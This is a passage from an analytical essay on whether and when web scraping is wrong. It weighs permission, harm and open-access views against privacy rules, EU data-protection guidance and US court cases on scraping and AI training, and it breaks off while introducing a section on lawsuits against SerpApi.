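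### Saving a recipe

An obvious objection is that this view condemns almost everybody. The reader with the meal plan (a) copied 40 recipes and asked no one.

Defenders of the permission argument can answer that a site that posts recipes on an open page invites people to cook from them, and that keeping a copy is part of cooking. This answer is weaker when a reader uses a script on a site that forbids scripts, as the New York Times does. Defenders must then either condemn the reader or admit that the owner's stated wishes are not always decisive.

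The privacy argument has a better answer, which is that ingredients and methods are not personal data, so the meal plan raises no privacy question. If the reader also saved the cooks' names and the comments, the GDPR's household exemption would still cover her. The regulation's preamble lists private correspondence and address books as examples of exempt activity, and a folder of recipes is similar. The exemption also covers sharing the folder with a few friends (b), but not publishing the free dataset (c) or selling a neighbour a plan with the cooks' names in it for five dollars.

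It is less certain that the exemption covers large private collections. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a Czech man who had put up a camera to protect his family after someone broke his windows. The camera also filmed the public street, and the Court held that the filming was not purely personal, although he alone had direct access to the recordings. By analogy, a person who scraped thousands of strangers' dating profiles into a private folder might not be exempt either.

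The exemption covers the reader because of why she copies and who will see the result. To that extent, EU law departs from the pure form of the view, in which only collection matters. Solove and Hartzog mention the exemption as a possible model for other scraping rules. A follower of Nissenbaum can accept it without conceding anything, because people who post on an open page expect others to keep an occasional copy.

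### What EU law asks of everyone else

Anyone outside the exemption needs a legal ground before collecting personal data, including the makers of both the free dataset (c) and the app (d). For most private scrapers that ground has to be legitimate interest, and regulators have disagreed about whether a wish to make money qualifies.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published guidance on 1 May 2024 saying that scraping by private individuals and companies was almost always illegal. It made exceptions for a small hobby project whose maker shares the results with only a few friends, and for some narrowly targeted scraping, such as a company searching news sites for reports about itself. As Solove and Hartzog recount, the AP ruled out scraping the internet to build and resell profiles of people, and scraping social media to decide whether someone gets insurance. It also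 maintained that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate. The AP thus combined the collection view with the commercialisation view for personal data.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that position on 4 October 2024 in *KNLTB* (C-621/22), a case that did not involve scraping. The Dutch lawn tennis association, the KNLTB, had passed its members' details to two sponsors for a fee, and the AP had fined it 525,000 euros. The AP argued that an interest was legitimate only if some law recognised it. The Court held that no such recognition is needed and that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. It left the outcome to the court in Amsterdam, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A profit motive therefore does not disqualify a scraper, but she must still show that she needs the data and that the rights of the people in it do not outweigh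 her interest.

The EDPB applied the same test to AI in its draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted in July. The draft covers private organisations that scrape outside websites, or hire someone to do it, in order to train generative AI. It leaves out public bodies and data brokers who scrape only to supply others. On the recipe ladder it deals with the AI company (f) alone, though the GDPR itself still applies to the published dataset and the apps. The company must meet three conditions:

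1. **Interest.** It has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. If it does not yet know how people will use the model, it should at least say whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific.
2. **Necessity.** It needs personal data for that purpose, and no equally effective method would intrude less. Collecting from fewer sites may be such a method, and so may artificial data.
3. **Balance.** The rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. This depends on how sensitive the data is, how much the company takes, what could happen to people as a result, and what they could reasonably expect.

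In the board's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to develop and market a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, fails the third condition. A company that builds a text model will generally pass if it takes only freely accessible pages where people have plainly made the content public, respects copyright owners' objections, and limits what the model can memorise and repeat. It does not have to ask each author, so the draft requires much less than the permission argument does.

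Under the board's draft, the company also does not have to notify people individually where doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer that scrapes 20 years of forum posts by perhaps millions of people may instead publish a notice on its website, if it also takes suitable safeguards. But one that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 members, with their names and email addresses, must inform each of them. A larger scrape can therefore carry a lighter duty to notify, although its size counts against the company in the balancing test.

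Data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation has stronger protection, and legitimate interest alone does not justify collecting it. The OkCupid dataset contained a lot of it. By analogy with a 2019 ruling about search engines, the board suggests some leeway for a company that collects such data by accident, provided that the company filters its sources beforehand and deletes any sensitive data it still collects. Solove and Hartzog argue that nearly all personal data might count as sensitive, because a company can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Most scraping of personal data would then be unlawful.

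Under the EDPB draft, a company should leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a CAPTCHA or similar means. Such opposition also affects the balance of interests, because people who know that a platform blocks scrapers and forbids AI training on their posts cannot reasonably expect a company to scrape and train on them anyway.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting that a company may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but complains that the requirements do not always reflect this. The American privacy group EPIC asked the board to go further, with the slogan "There is nothing innovative in violating people's privacy to make more money." EPIC objects to the collection itself, but evidently thinks that the profit motive strengthens its case. On 17 November 2026, 18 days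 after the consultation closed, the EDPB still listed only the first version of the guidelines.

### Whether scrapers respect a refusal

If permission matters, the simplest way for a scraper to respect it is to skip content whose owners have said no. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for such refusals in CommonPool, a free research dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. Its makers drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and released links to the images instead of the images themselves, so everyone who uses the dataset has to scrape the images again. By July 2025, CommonPool had been downloaded more than 2 million times.

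The researchers searched captions, pictures and the technical data inside image files for copyright notices. They found 1.22 million among 47.7 million English-language samples, about 2.6 percent, and estimate from this that the full dataset has at least 122 million. They also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in a smaller English-language subset. Of the samples from those domains, 60 percent came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

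Neither figure directly counts the people whom the makers of CommonPool ignored. A copyright notice identifies an owner without forbidding anything in particular, and most of the notices were in file data that visitors never see. Terms that prohibit scraping are a plain refusal, but they come from whichever company stores the image. A photographer may show a picture on her own website while another firm hosts the file, and she may never have read that firm's terms.

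In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) asked who is behind opt-outs from AI training. In October 2026 he checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for opt-out signals. Only 1.3 percent had one. Depending on the country, 15 to 78 percent of these signals were default settings of a platform or hosting company.

The Czech figure was the highest, mainly because of Shoptet, which runs online shops for small businesses. In August or September 2026, it apparently added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files, which the customers could change. About 60 percent of its Czech shops carry the line, and about 1 percent carry one that permits everything. Without Shoptet, the share of Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, default opt-outs appear on 60 to 95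 percent of sites, while those that owners have to switch on appear on 2.1 percent at most.

These figures probably exaggerate the role of platforms. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which misses many sites that block its crawler, and the owners of those sites are more likely to have made a choice. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, defaults accounted for 30 percent of opt-outs, compared with 71 percent on his Slovak list.

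A scraper who meets an opt-out therefore cannot be sure that the site's owner chose it. The lack of an opt-out is no clearer, since a shop on a platform that doesn't write one is open to AI crawlers even if its owner never considered the question. This is a serious problem for the permission argument, which depends on some record of what owners want. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* makes a similar point against the EDPB, questioning how far anyone should rely on a file built for robots as a guide to a person's wishes. Zyte sells scraping services and would gain from a looser rule, but Lawenda's results give its objection some support. The EDPB's draft partly accounts for the problem, since a block changes what people can expect only if they know about it.

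Lawenda notes that a platform could instead ask each owner when she sets up her site, as Cloudflare does with new domains. That would record a real decision by the owner of the recipe site, but not by the cooks or the people who comment on their recipes.

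## The view that harm to the source is the line

A third view gives much less weight to permission. On this view, a scraper does wrong when she leaves the source worse off, and the wrong is more serious the more the source loses. Copying a page is not wrong in itself, and neither is earning money from the copy. The source's main losses are the cost of answering the scraper's requests and the people who may use the scraper's product instead.

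The idea resembles the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), that society may interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others. But Mill thought that someone who loses in fair competition has no right to protection, and that society should step in only against force, fraud or treachery. If a rival writes better recipes and wins half of the recipe site's visitors, the site may lose more than it could to a scraper, yet nobody has wronged it. Defenders of the harm view therefore have to explain which losses count. They usually answer that a loss counts when it comes from someone's use of the source's own material.

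### What the recipe site loses

Suppose 10,000 readers each run a script that saves 40 recipes, and the maker of the recipe app copies each of the site's 5,000 pages once. The readers send 400,000 requests and the app maker sends 5,000, so judged by server load alone, the readers do more harm. But if the code of a page takes up 100 kilobytes and the site pays ten cents per gigabyte, serving all the readers costs it only four dollars. They could do real damage only by running their scripts at about the same time, since 400,000 requests in an hour is 111 a second, enough to bring down a small server.

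Substitution costs the site far more. Suppose each of the app's 50,000 users makes four visits a month to the app instead of the site, and advertisers pay the site $10 per thousand visits. The site then loses 200,000 visits, or $2,000, a month. If the maker removes the app's advertisements and runs it at her own expense, she earns nothing and the site still loses $2,000. If she charges a subscription instead and keeps one user in twenty, the site loses 10,000 visits, or $100.

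Private copies can also replace visits. If each of the 10,000 readers cooks from her saved copy and skips four visits before deleting it, the site loses 40,000 visits, worth $400.

| Use | Requests to the site | Visits lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 readers save 40 recipes each | 400,000, once | 40,000, in one month | $400, in one month |
| App with advertisements, 50,000 users | 5,000, once | 200,000 a month | $2,000 a month |
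| Same app, free and without advertisements | 5,000, once | 200,000 a month | $2,000 a month |
| Subscription app, 2,500 users | 5,000, once | 10,000 a month | $100 a month |

These results count against the commercialisation view, because the free app does twenty times as much damage as the paid one. A royalty on revenue, as in India's proposal, would bring the site nothing from the free app, whereas a defender of the harm view would ask its maker to pay $2,000 a month or take it down. If she paid, the site would have no complaint on that view, even if she had never asked permission.

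The readers are a problem for the harm view. Each costs the site four cents, which seems too little to matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should not ignore effects because they are tiny, since an act can be wrong as one of many that together do serious harm. Anyone who accepts his argument must conclude that private copying is innocent only while few people do it, or while they gain more than the site loses.

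The loss also depends on what the app's users would otherwise have done. If half of them would never have visited the site, the loss is $1,000 instead of $2,000. If the app links to the original pages, the site might even gain visitors. Neither the scraper nor the site can directly observe what users would have done, and courts have decided several cases because of the same difficulty of proof.

### The cost of answering requests

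An early American case concerned server load. Bidder's Edge, a company that let shoppers compare online auctions, sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, roughly 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received. eBay's servers handled the load, but in 2000 a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop because other companies might do the same, and their combined requests could slow or crash the site. His reasoning resembles Parfit's, since he judged a small burden by what would happen if many companies imposed it.

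The California Supreme Court limited this kind of claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel employees. The court ruled for him because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor threatened to impair them. Intel's objection to the emails and the time its staff spent on them did not amount to an injury to its machines. Under this rule, a website owner must show more than an unwanted request, whether from a company or a hobbyist.

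Wikipedia is a good test of the harm view because its text and most of its pictures carry licences that allow anyone to reuse them, including for profit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, therefore has little ground to object to copying or commercial use in itself, but it does object to the load on its servers. In April 2025 it reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, and that most of the increase came from automated programs, some of them collecting material for AI training.

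The foundation also found that bots made about 35 percent of page views but caused 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so the foundation keeps copies of these in data centres near them. Bots also work through obscure pages, which the main data centres must supply at greater cost. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some readers had slow connections for about an hour. The foundation could normally have handled such a rush, but bots were already using much of the spare capacity.

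The Wikimedia Foundation wrote, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." Since 2021 it has sold a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which gives heavy commercial users a separate, fast and reliable supply of its content. Google became the first paying customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. Companies can also download bulk copies of Wikipedia for free, so the fee is for the service and not for permission to profit. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, gets free access to the service, which suggests that the foundation also considers who can afford to pay.

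Such a fee does not make up for lost readers. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human visits were down about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It blamed social media, as well as AI tools and search engines that answer questions directly. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but its volunteers and donors come from its readers.

### Two rulings on books and AI

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fourth fair use factor, market harm, to AI training in the same week of June 2025. Both ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before them, but they disagreed about which losses count as harm.

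In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how the company downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, knowing that both collections contained pirated copies. Anthropic later bought printed books in large numbers and scanned them. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on some of them.

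In a summary quoted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), Alsup judged these uses separately. He found that the training was fair because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. He also found it fair to scan the printed books, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not distribute the digital copies. But he ruled that the company had no right to keep pirated copies in its library.

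Anthropic sells access to Claude, but that evidently did not make the training unfair. Alsup saw no relevant harm from the training. According to the law firm Kilpatrick, he found that Claude neither reproduced the authors' books for its users nor displaced demand for them. The authors might have earned fees by licensing their books for training, but he held that the Copyright Act does not entitle them to that market. The pirated library did cause harm, even though Anthropic sold nobody access to it, because each pirated book took the place of one the company could have bought.

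Alsup's comments on piracy are harder to reconcile with the harm view because they treat the taking itself as the wrong. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright cases, he calls piracy of books that are otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses the files for a transformative purpose and then discards them. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it no longer meant to use for training. The company later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over pirated copies.

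In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta first tried to license books from publishers, as Publishers Weekly reports, and then took them from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's purpose as commercial, even though Llama was free to download, because the company expected its AI products to earn a great deal. He still ruled for Meta. The law firm MBHB points out in *Copywrong* that Chhabria, unlike Alsup, did not treat the pirated books separately.

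Chhabria was much more worried about competition from the models' output. Someone can use a language model to write new books that copy no sentence from existing ones but crowd them out of the market. He called this market dilution and wrote, as quoted by Legal Newsline, that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". He thought famous authors might keep their sales, but that AI-generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", according to Publishers Weekly.

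Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books but which nobody thinks injures existing authors. Chhabria replied in his ruling that the comparison fails because one person with a model can produce countless works in very little time.

Alsup and Chhabria would also treat the recipe site differently. Suppose an AI company trains a model on the 5,000 recipes (f), and its users generate new bread recipes, none of which repeats a line from the site. The site loses visitors. The model resembles an honest rival because its text is new, but it also resembles the app because it learned from the site. Alsup would count only losses caused by copies or close substitutes. Chhabria would also count losses from the flood of new recipes, if the site could prove them.

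*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, explains that Chhabria considered "indirect substitution" highly relevant but found that the authors suing Meta had not properly raised it. He also rejected Meta's argument that making developers pay for training text would be against the public interest. Publishers Weekly quotes his prediction that plaintiffs "will often win" when they bring better evidence of market effects. Meta's victory on training was therefore narrower than Anthropic's, although Meta won on both kinds of copying that Alsup had separated.

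### The Copyright Office on research and competition

The Copyright Office had already taken a position close to Chhabria's. In the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released on 9 May 2025, it recognised dilution as a form of market harm but acknowledged that the idea was new. The report does not bind courts.

The Office considers non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair if it does not let anyone reproduce parts of the works in a model's output. It considers a use unlikely to be fair if a developer copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted content that competes with them, when a licence was reasonably available. The Office expects many uses to fall somewhere in between.

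The Office's examples at the two ends of the spectrum differ in several ways at once, so they support the commercialisation view less than they first appear to. The researcher earns no money, competes with nobody and has not used pirated copies, and the examples cannot show which of these differences matters most. A free model that drew readers away from its sources would earn nothing, like the researcher, but would affect the market as the developer does. A commercial program that checked texts for plagiarism might earn money without replacing anything that people read. Both cases have a clear answer under the harm view, while the Office leaves them to the full four-factor analysis.

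### Building standards that anyone can read

*ASTM v. UpCodes* is the closest of these cases to the recipe app. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a non-profit organisation, writes technical standards and sells them to fund the work. Governments often make such standards law by citing them, without reprinting the text. UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, posted ten ASTM standards word for word. Philadelphia and other places had made those ten binding by adopting a building code that refers to them.

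Anyone with a free UpCodes account can read the standards. Subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks, notes and AI tools. ASTM asked for an order to take the standards down while the case continued, but a district court refused. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal because UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

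1. **Purpose.** ASTM writes standards to improve industry practice, while UpCodes posts them so that people can find out what the law requires. The court considered that purpose different enough to be transformative even though UpCodes had changed nothing.
2. **Nature of the work.** Technical standards are factual, and their place in the law weakens their copyright protection further.
3. **Amount.** UpCodes copied whole standards, but people need all of the text to comply with the law.
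4. **Market harm.** UpCodes's copies could replace ASTM's, but the evidence of lost income was "equivocal".

The court found that commerciality "does little to help either party". Subscribers paid for UpCodes's tools, not the standards, which they could read for free. The site might gain visitors by posting the standards, but the judges gave such indirect benefits less weight than direct profits.

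The court was more interested in what ASTM had lost, but it had little evidence of this. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, and nobody had shown that free access to the old versions reduced sales of the new ones. The court also did not know how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that had become law. It acknowledged that the public would suffer too if the losses were large enough to stop ASTM from writing standards. As LawNext (2026) notes, the ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so better evidence could still change the result.

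LawNext adds that a federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar result in 2023, in a case that ASTM helped bring against Public.Resource.Org. The courts let both Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, and UpCodes, a business, keep posting the standards.

Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* objects that the Third Circuit favoured UpCodes for giving the standards away and charging for something else. This is a good objection on the harm view, because a free copy can replace more sales than a paid one. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications*, from a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the court should have given more weight to the commercial nature of the use, since UpCodes had copied a competitor's work without commenting on it or altering it.

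The ruling would help the maker of the recipe app only a little. Bread recipes are not legally binding, so she could not claim that she had to copy them to tell people what the law is. She would have to rely on the site failing to prove a loss, and the site could probably prove one if it showed that it was losing 200,000 visits a month.

### A rival legal search engine

Less than six months later, the same court ruled against a company whose customers never saw the material it had copied. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the company had copied headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service that Thomson Reuters owns. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law. Westlaw's editors place them above court opinions, which nobody owns, and link each one to the relevant passage.

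Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built an AI search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. To train it, Ross bought some 25,000 memos from another company, LegalEase. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes and most often took the "great" answer from the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The lower court, the District of Delaware, said LegalEase had told the writers not to simply copy and paste. For 2,243 headnotes, it found the resemblance too close for any reasonable juror to doubt the copying.

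Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued. Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair.

According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court started from the purpose of the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that does the same. Training a program in between made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but found the headnotes quicker, and the court did not accept convenience as a justification. The headnotes were largely factual, which counted slightly in Ross's favour, but market harm counted against it because it was building a substitute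 for Westlaw.

The court gave weight to Ross's commercial purpose mainly because Ross was competing with Westlaw. In the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves emphasises that Ross wanted its for-profit platform to take customers from Westlaw, and she calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Even a profitable business could have argued that it served a different purpose and harmed no market if it had used the headnotes to build a product that lawyers would not buy in place of Westlaw.

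Ross had tried to separate its private copying from its public product. Its questions to the court, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, described its use of the headnotes as "internal" and pointed out that the search engine's answers infringed nothing. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) contrasts what Ross did with merely studying legal writing or doing internal research. The contrast is the reporter's own. In the passage TechSpot quotes, Montgomery-Reeves calls training "an intermediate step" and then considers the platform it was for. Because Ross had built a product, the ruling doesn't settle whether purely internal research would be fair.

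An earlier decision in the case came closer to the question. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the lower court, thought the copying would be transformative if Ross's program had analyzed only the headnotes' language patterns to learn how to produce quotations from opinions. He distinguished this from learning to reproduce the editors' creative drafting, though either could go into a product. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* quotes the passage. In 2025 Bibas decided against Ross on fair use.

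*UpCodes* and *Ross* are good evidence against a simple commercial test, because both defendants were businesses and only one lost. But they fit the harm view imperfectly. UpCodes showed its users exact copies of ASTM's standards and was still likely to win, while Ross lost even though its customers saw only public court opinions. The evidence of harm explains part of the difference. Before the *Ross* ruling, the law firm Sterne Kessler observed that ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes took over its market, while Thomson Reuters appeared to have more concrete evidence. The court also considered why each company had copied. UpCodes could not publish the law without the standards, but Ross could have built its product without the headnotes.

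That last fact is a problem for anyone who reads *Ross* as a ruling about harm alone. If Ross had paid people to write fresh questions from the free opinions, it might have built much the same search engine, and Westlaw might have lost the same customers. The copying may therefore have caused little of the loss, perhaps the customers Ross won because it was ready sooner. The headnotes did save Ross time and money, but objecting to that saving is closer to Pitney's 1918 complaint about reaping where one has not sown than to a claim of harm.

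Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. If the criticism is right, there was less for Ross to infringe. Ross's program wrote no text of its own, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case. The article also reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in such cases almost at once.

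### Taking without loss

The main objection to the harm view is that someone can wrong another person without harming him, as Ripstein's napping stranger does. If harm is the only test, a scraper who copies all 5,000 recipes into a folder she never opens has done nothing seriously wrong, even if the site's owner had plainly asked her not to.

One reply is that harmless acts can belong to a harmful practice. If strangers could nap in any empty house, nobody would feel secure at home, so a rule against it prevents harm even when a particular nap does none. The judge in the eBay case reasoned similarly about server load. Ripstein could answer that this reverses the explanation, since people would feel insecure because the house is theirs to control. The reply also applies only weakly to the recipe site, which would lose only a few dollars even if thousands of people kept recipe files they never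 opened.

A better reply is that the bed's owner cannot use it while the stranger is in it, so someone has to decide who may use it. The site's owner keeps full use of the recipes however many people copy them. Thomas Jefferson made this point about ideas in 1813, when he wrote that a person who lights his candle from another's takes nothing from the other's light. Defenders of the harm view can therefore accept that the napper does wrong and deny that the scraper does. But they must also accept that the wishes of the site's owner carry no weight of their own, which some people will find hard to believe.

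The reply is weaker for personal data. The woman with coeliac disease loses nothing when someone copies her comment into a file, but she may lose a lot if an insurer buys the file a year later. A defender of the view can count the risk of such losses as harm and so condemn the copying from the start. The OkCupid dataset was dangerous from the day its makers published it, whether or not anyone had misused it.

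Some defenders might treat the loss of control as a harm in itself. That would explain why the woman has a complaint even if no insurer ever sees the file. But then every unwanted copy is harmful by definition, and the harm view becomes the same as the permission argument. A defender who wants to keep them distinct has to say that a copy is harmless if it creates no cost and no real risk, even when the person it came from would have refused permission.

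## The view that public pages are open to everyone, businesses included

A fourth view is that if a website sends a page to anyone who requests it, anyone may copy it, by hand or with a program, and use the contents for a hobby or a business. Most defenders of this view still accept copyright and privacy law. On the recipe ladder, they would allow a subscription app (e) that gave only ingredients and plain directions. They could still object to the free dataset (c), because it republishes the cooks' photographs and prose.

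Companies whose business is scraping tend to hold this view. Julien Khaleghy runs SerpApi, a Texas company that copies Google's search results and sells them in a form that programs can use. In a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, he calls "open access to usable information" the internet's founding principle. Digital rights groups are divided. When LinkedIn fought a scraper called hiQ in court, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Archive and the search engine DuckDuckGo filed a brief supporting hiQ. EPIC supported LinkedIn to protect its users' privacy.

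### The case for open pages

The simplest argument is that scraping is like reading. A shopper may walk around three supermarkets and write down the price of bread in each. If she may do the same by eye on three websites, it is hard to see why she needs permission to have a program do it faster. An opinion piece in Search Engine Journal argues that "a machine is allowed to read" everything on the open web, including Google's own pages.

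A second argument is that facts belong to nobody. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher copied a Kansas phone company's listings into a larger directory after the phone company refused to license them. Both firms sold advertising in their directories. The US Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because names and numbers are facts, and the labour of collecting them does not create a copyright. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor conceded that this may seem unfair to the collector, but thought it was how copyright lets people build on one another's information. Her answer is nearly the opposite of Pitney's in 1918. In the EU, by contrast, the law has since 1996 let someone who invests substantially in a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if it contains only facts.

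Defenders also point out that search engines, price comparison sites and web archives have to copy pages in bulk, and that many are businesses. A strict rule against commercial scraping would forbid Google Search unless Google first got permission from every site in its index.

Such a rule could also protect companies that already have the data. Google built its index by crawling other people's sites, but it sells little access to the results. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), Google caps its Custom Search service at 10,000 queries a day, has closed it to new customers and will shut it down on 1 January 2027. SerpApi charges $9 to $25 per thousand searches, compared with Google's $5, but customers including Nvidia, Uber and Adobe use it because Google will not sell them the volume they need.

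This last argument is good against a dominant platform but weak against the recipe site, which has no monopoly. If every business may freely copy open pages, Google may copy the recipe site just as a start-up may copy Google. Competition law can deal with a dominant firm more precisely. In September 2025, for example, a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, without requiring smaller sites to open up.

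### hiQ and LinkedIn

US courts have dealt with access to public pages mostly under laws other than fair use. The first important case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization".

hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn ordered it to stop and began blocking it. hiQ sued, since it had no business without the profiles. LinkedIn was developing an analytics product of its own at the time, which made the dispute look like an incumbent shutting out a competitor.

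Judge Edward Chen in San Francisco ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access while the case continued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his order in 2019 and again in 2022. It reasoned that the hacking law probably applies only to computers that restrict access, for example with a password. Public profiles have no such restriction, so on this reading visitors do not need authorisation, and LinkedIn could not impose that requirement by sending a letter.

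hiQ nevertheless lost. The author of *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, recounts that Chen later ruled for LinkedIn on breach of contract. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which banned scraping, and its contractors had used fake accounts to see pages behind the login. In December 2022 hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000, a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and the destruction of its data and code. By then it had largely gone out of business. The case is therefore a victory for the open-pages view on hacking law and a warning to any scraper that has signed up for an account.

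### Meta, X and Bright Data

Two lawsuits against Bright Data, an Israeli company, concerned scraping done without logging in. Bright Data sells ready-made datasets and tools that customers use to do their own scraping. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes Bright Data's customers as large companies, universities and small businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had once paid Bright Data to scrape other companies' sites.

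Bright Data said it used its Facebook and Instagram accounts only for advertising. When Meta complained in late 2022, Bright Data closed them and wrote that it rejected Meta's terms. It kept scraping pages that anyone could see. Meta sued in January 2023 for breach of contract.

Judge Chen heard the case and found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. In January 2024 he ruled that Meta's terms "do not bar logged-off scraping of public data", as quoted in Bright Data's announcement, and so did not prohibit selling that data either. But he was interpreting one company's terms, and did not hold that everyone has a right to scrape.

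Judge William Alsup went further in May 2024 when he dismissed a suit against the same company by X, formerly Twitter. X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, but X wanted to use its terms to stop anyone else from copying the posts. Alsup held that federal copyright law overrides such terms. He thought they would interfere with users' right to decide who may copy their posts, other people's right to fair use, and the public's freedom to use facts.

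His broader worry was about private control over public posts. He repeated the hiQ decision's warning that letting social media companies decide who may collect data they do not own and have made public "risks the possible creation of information monopolies that would disserve the public interest". *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*, also on Goldman's blog, quotes the passage.

This is a strong reason to deny X a veto, but it leaves users with a right that few of them can use. A person whose posts end up in a dataset would have to find out, register her copyright and then sue over posts that are each worth very little.

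X tried again with new allegations, and in November 2024 Alsup let its claims about access go ahead. According to X's account, which Alsup summarises in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), scrapers make up 3 to 5 percent of its traffic, but 10 to 20 percent at some moments and 99 percent of the requests for some parts of the site. X put the cost of the extra server capacity at more than $100 million a year. It also alleged that scraping on Bright Data's scale requires large numbers of fake accounts, because since July 2023 most posts have been visible only after logging in. X had yet to prove any of this. If the allegation about fake accounts is true, much of what Bright Data took was not public, and the view that public pages are open to everyone does not cover it.

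X's terms also distinguish users by how much they access, not by whether they make money from it. Since November 2024 the terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks them by requesting, viewing or accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours. A student who gathered 3 million posts in a day for her own study would owe $45,000, while a business that gathered 900,000 a day and sold them would owe nothing under this clause, though it would still be breaking X's ban on scraping. A person viewing one post a second would need more than 11 days to reach a million, so the clause is aimed at programs. Alsup's first ruling suggests that X would have trouble enforcing the clause as a charge for copying other people's posts, but X might have more success enforcing it as compensation for load on its servers.

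### One scraper and two lawsuits

Google and Reddit have both sued SerpApi over the same activity, with different results so far. Both relied on section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

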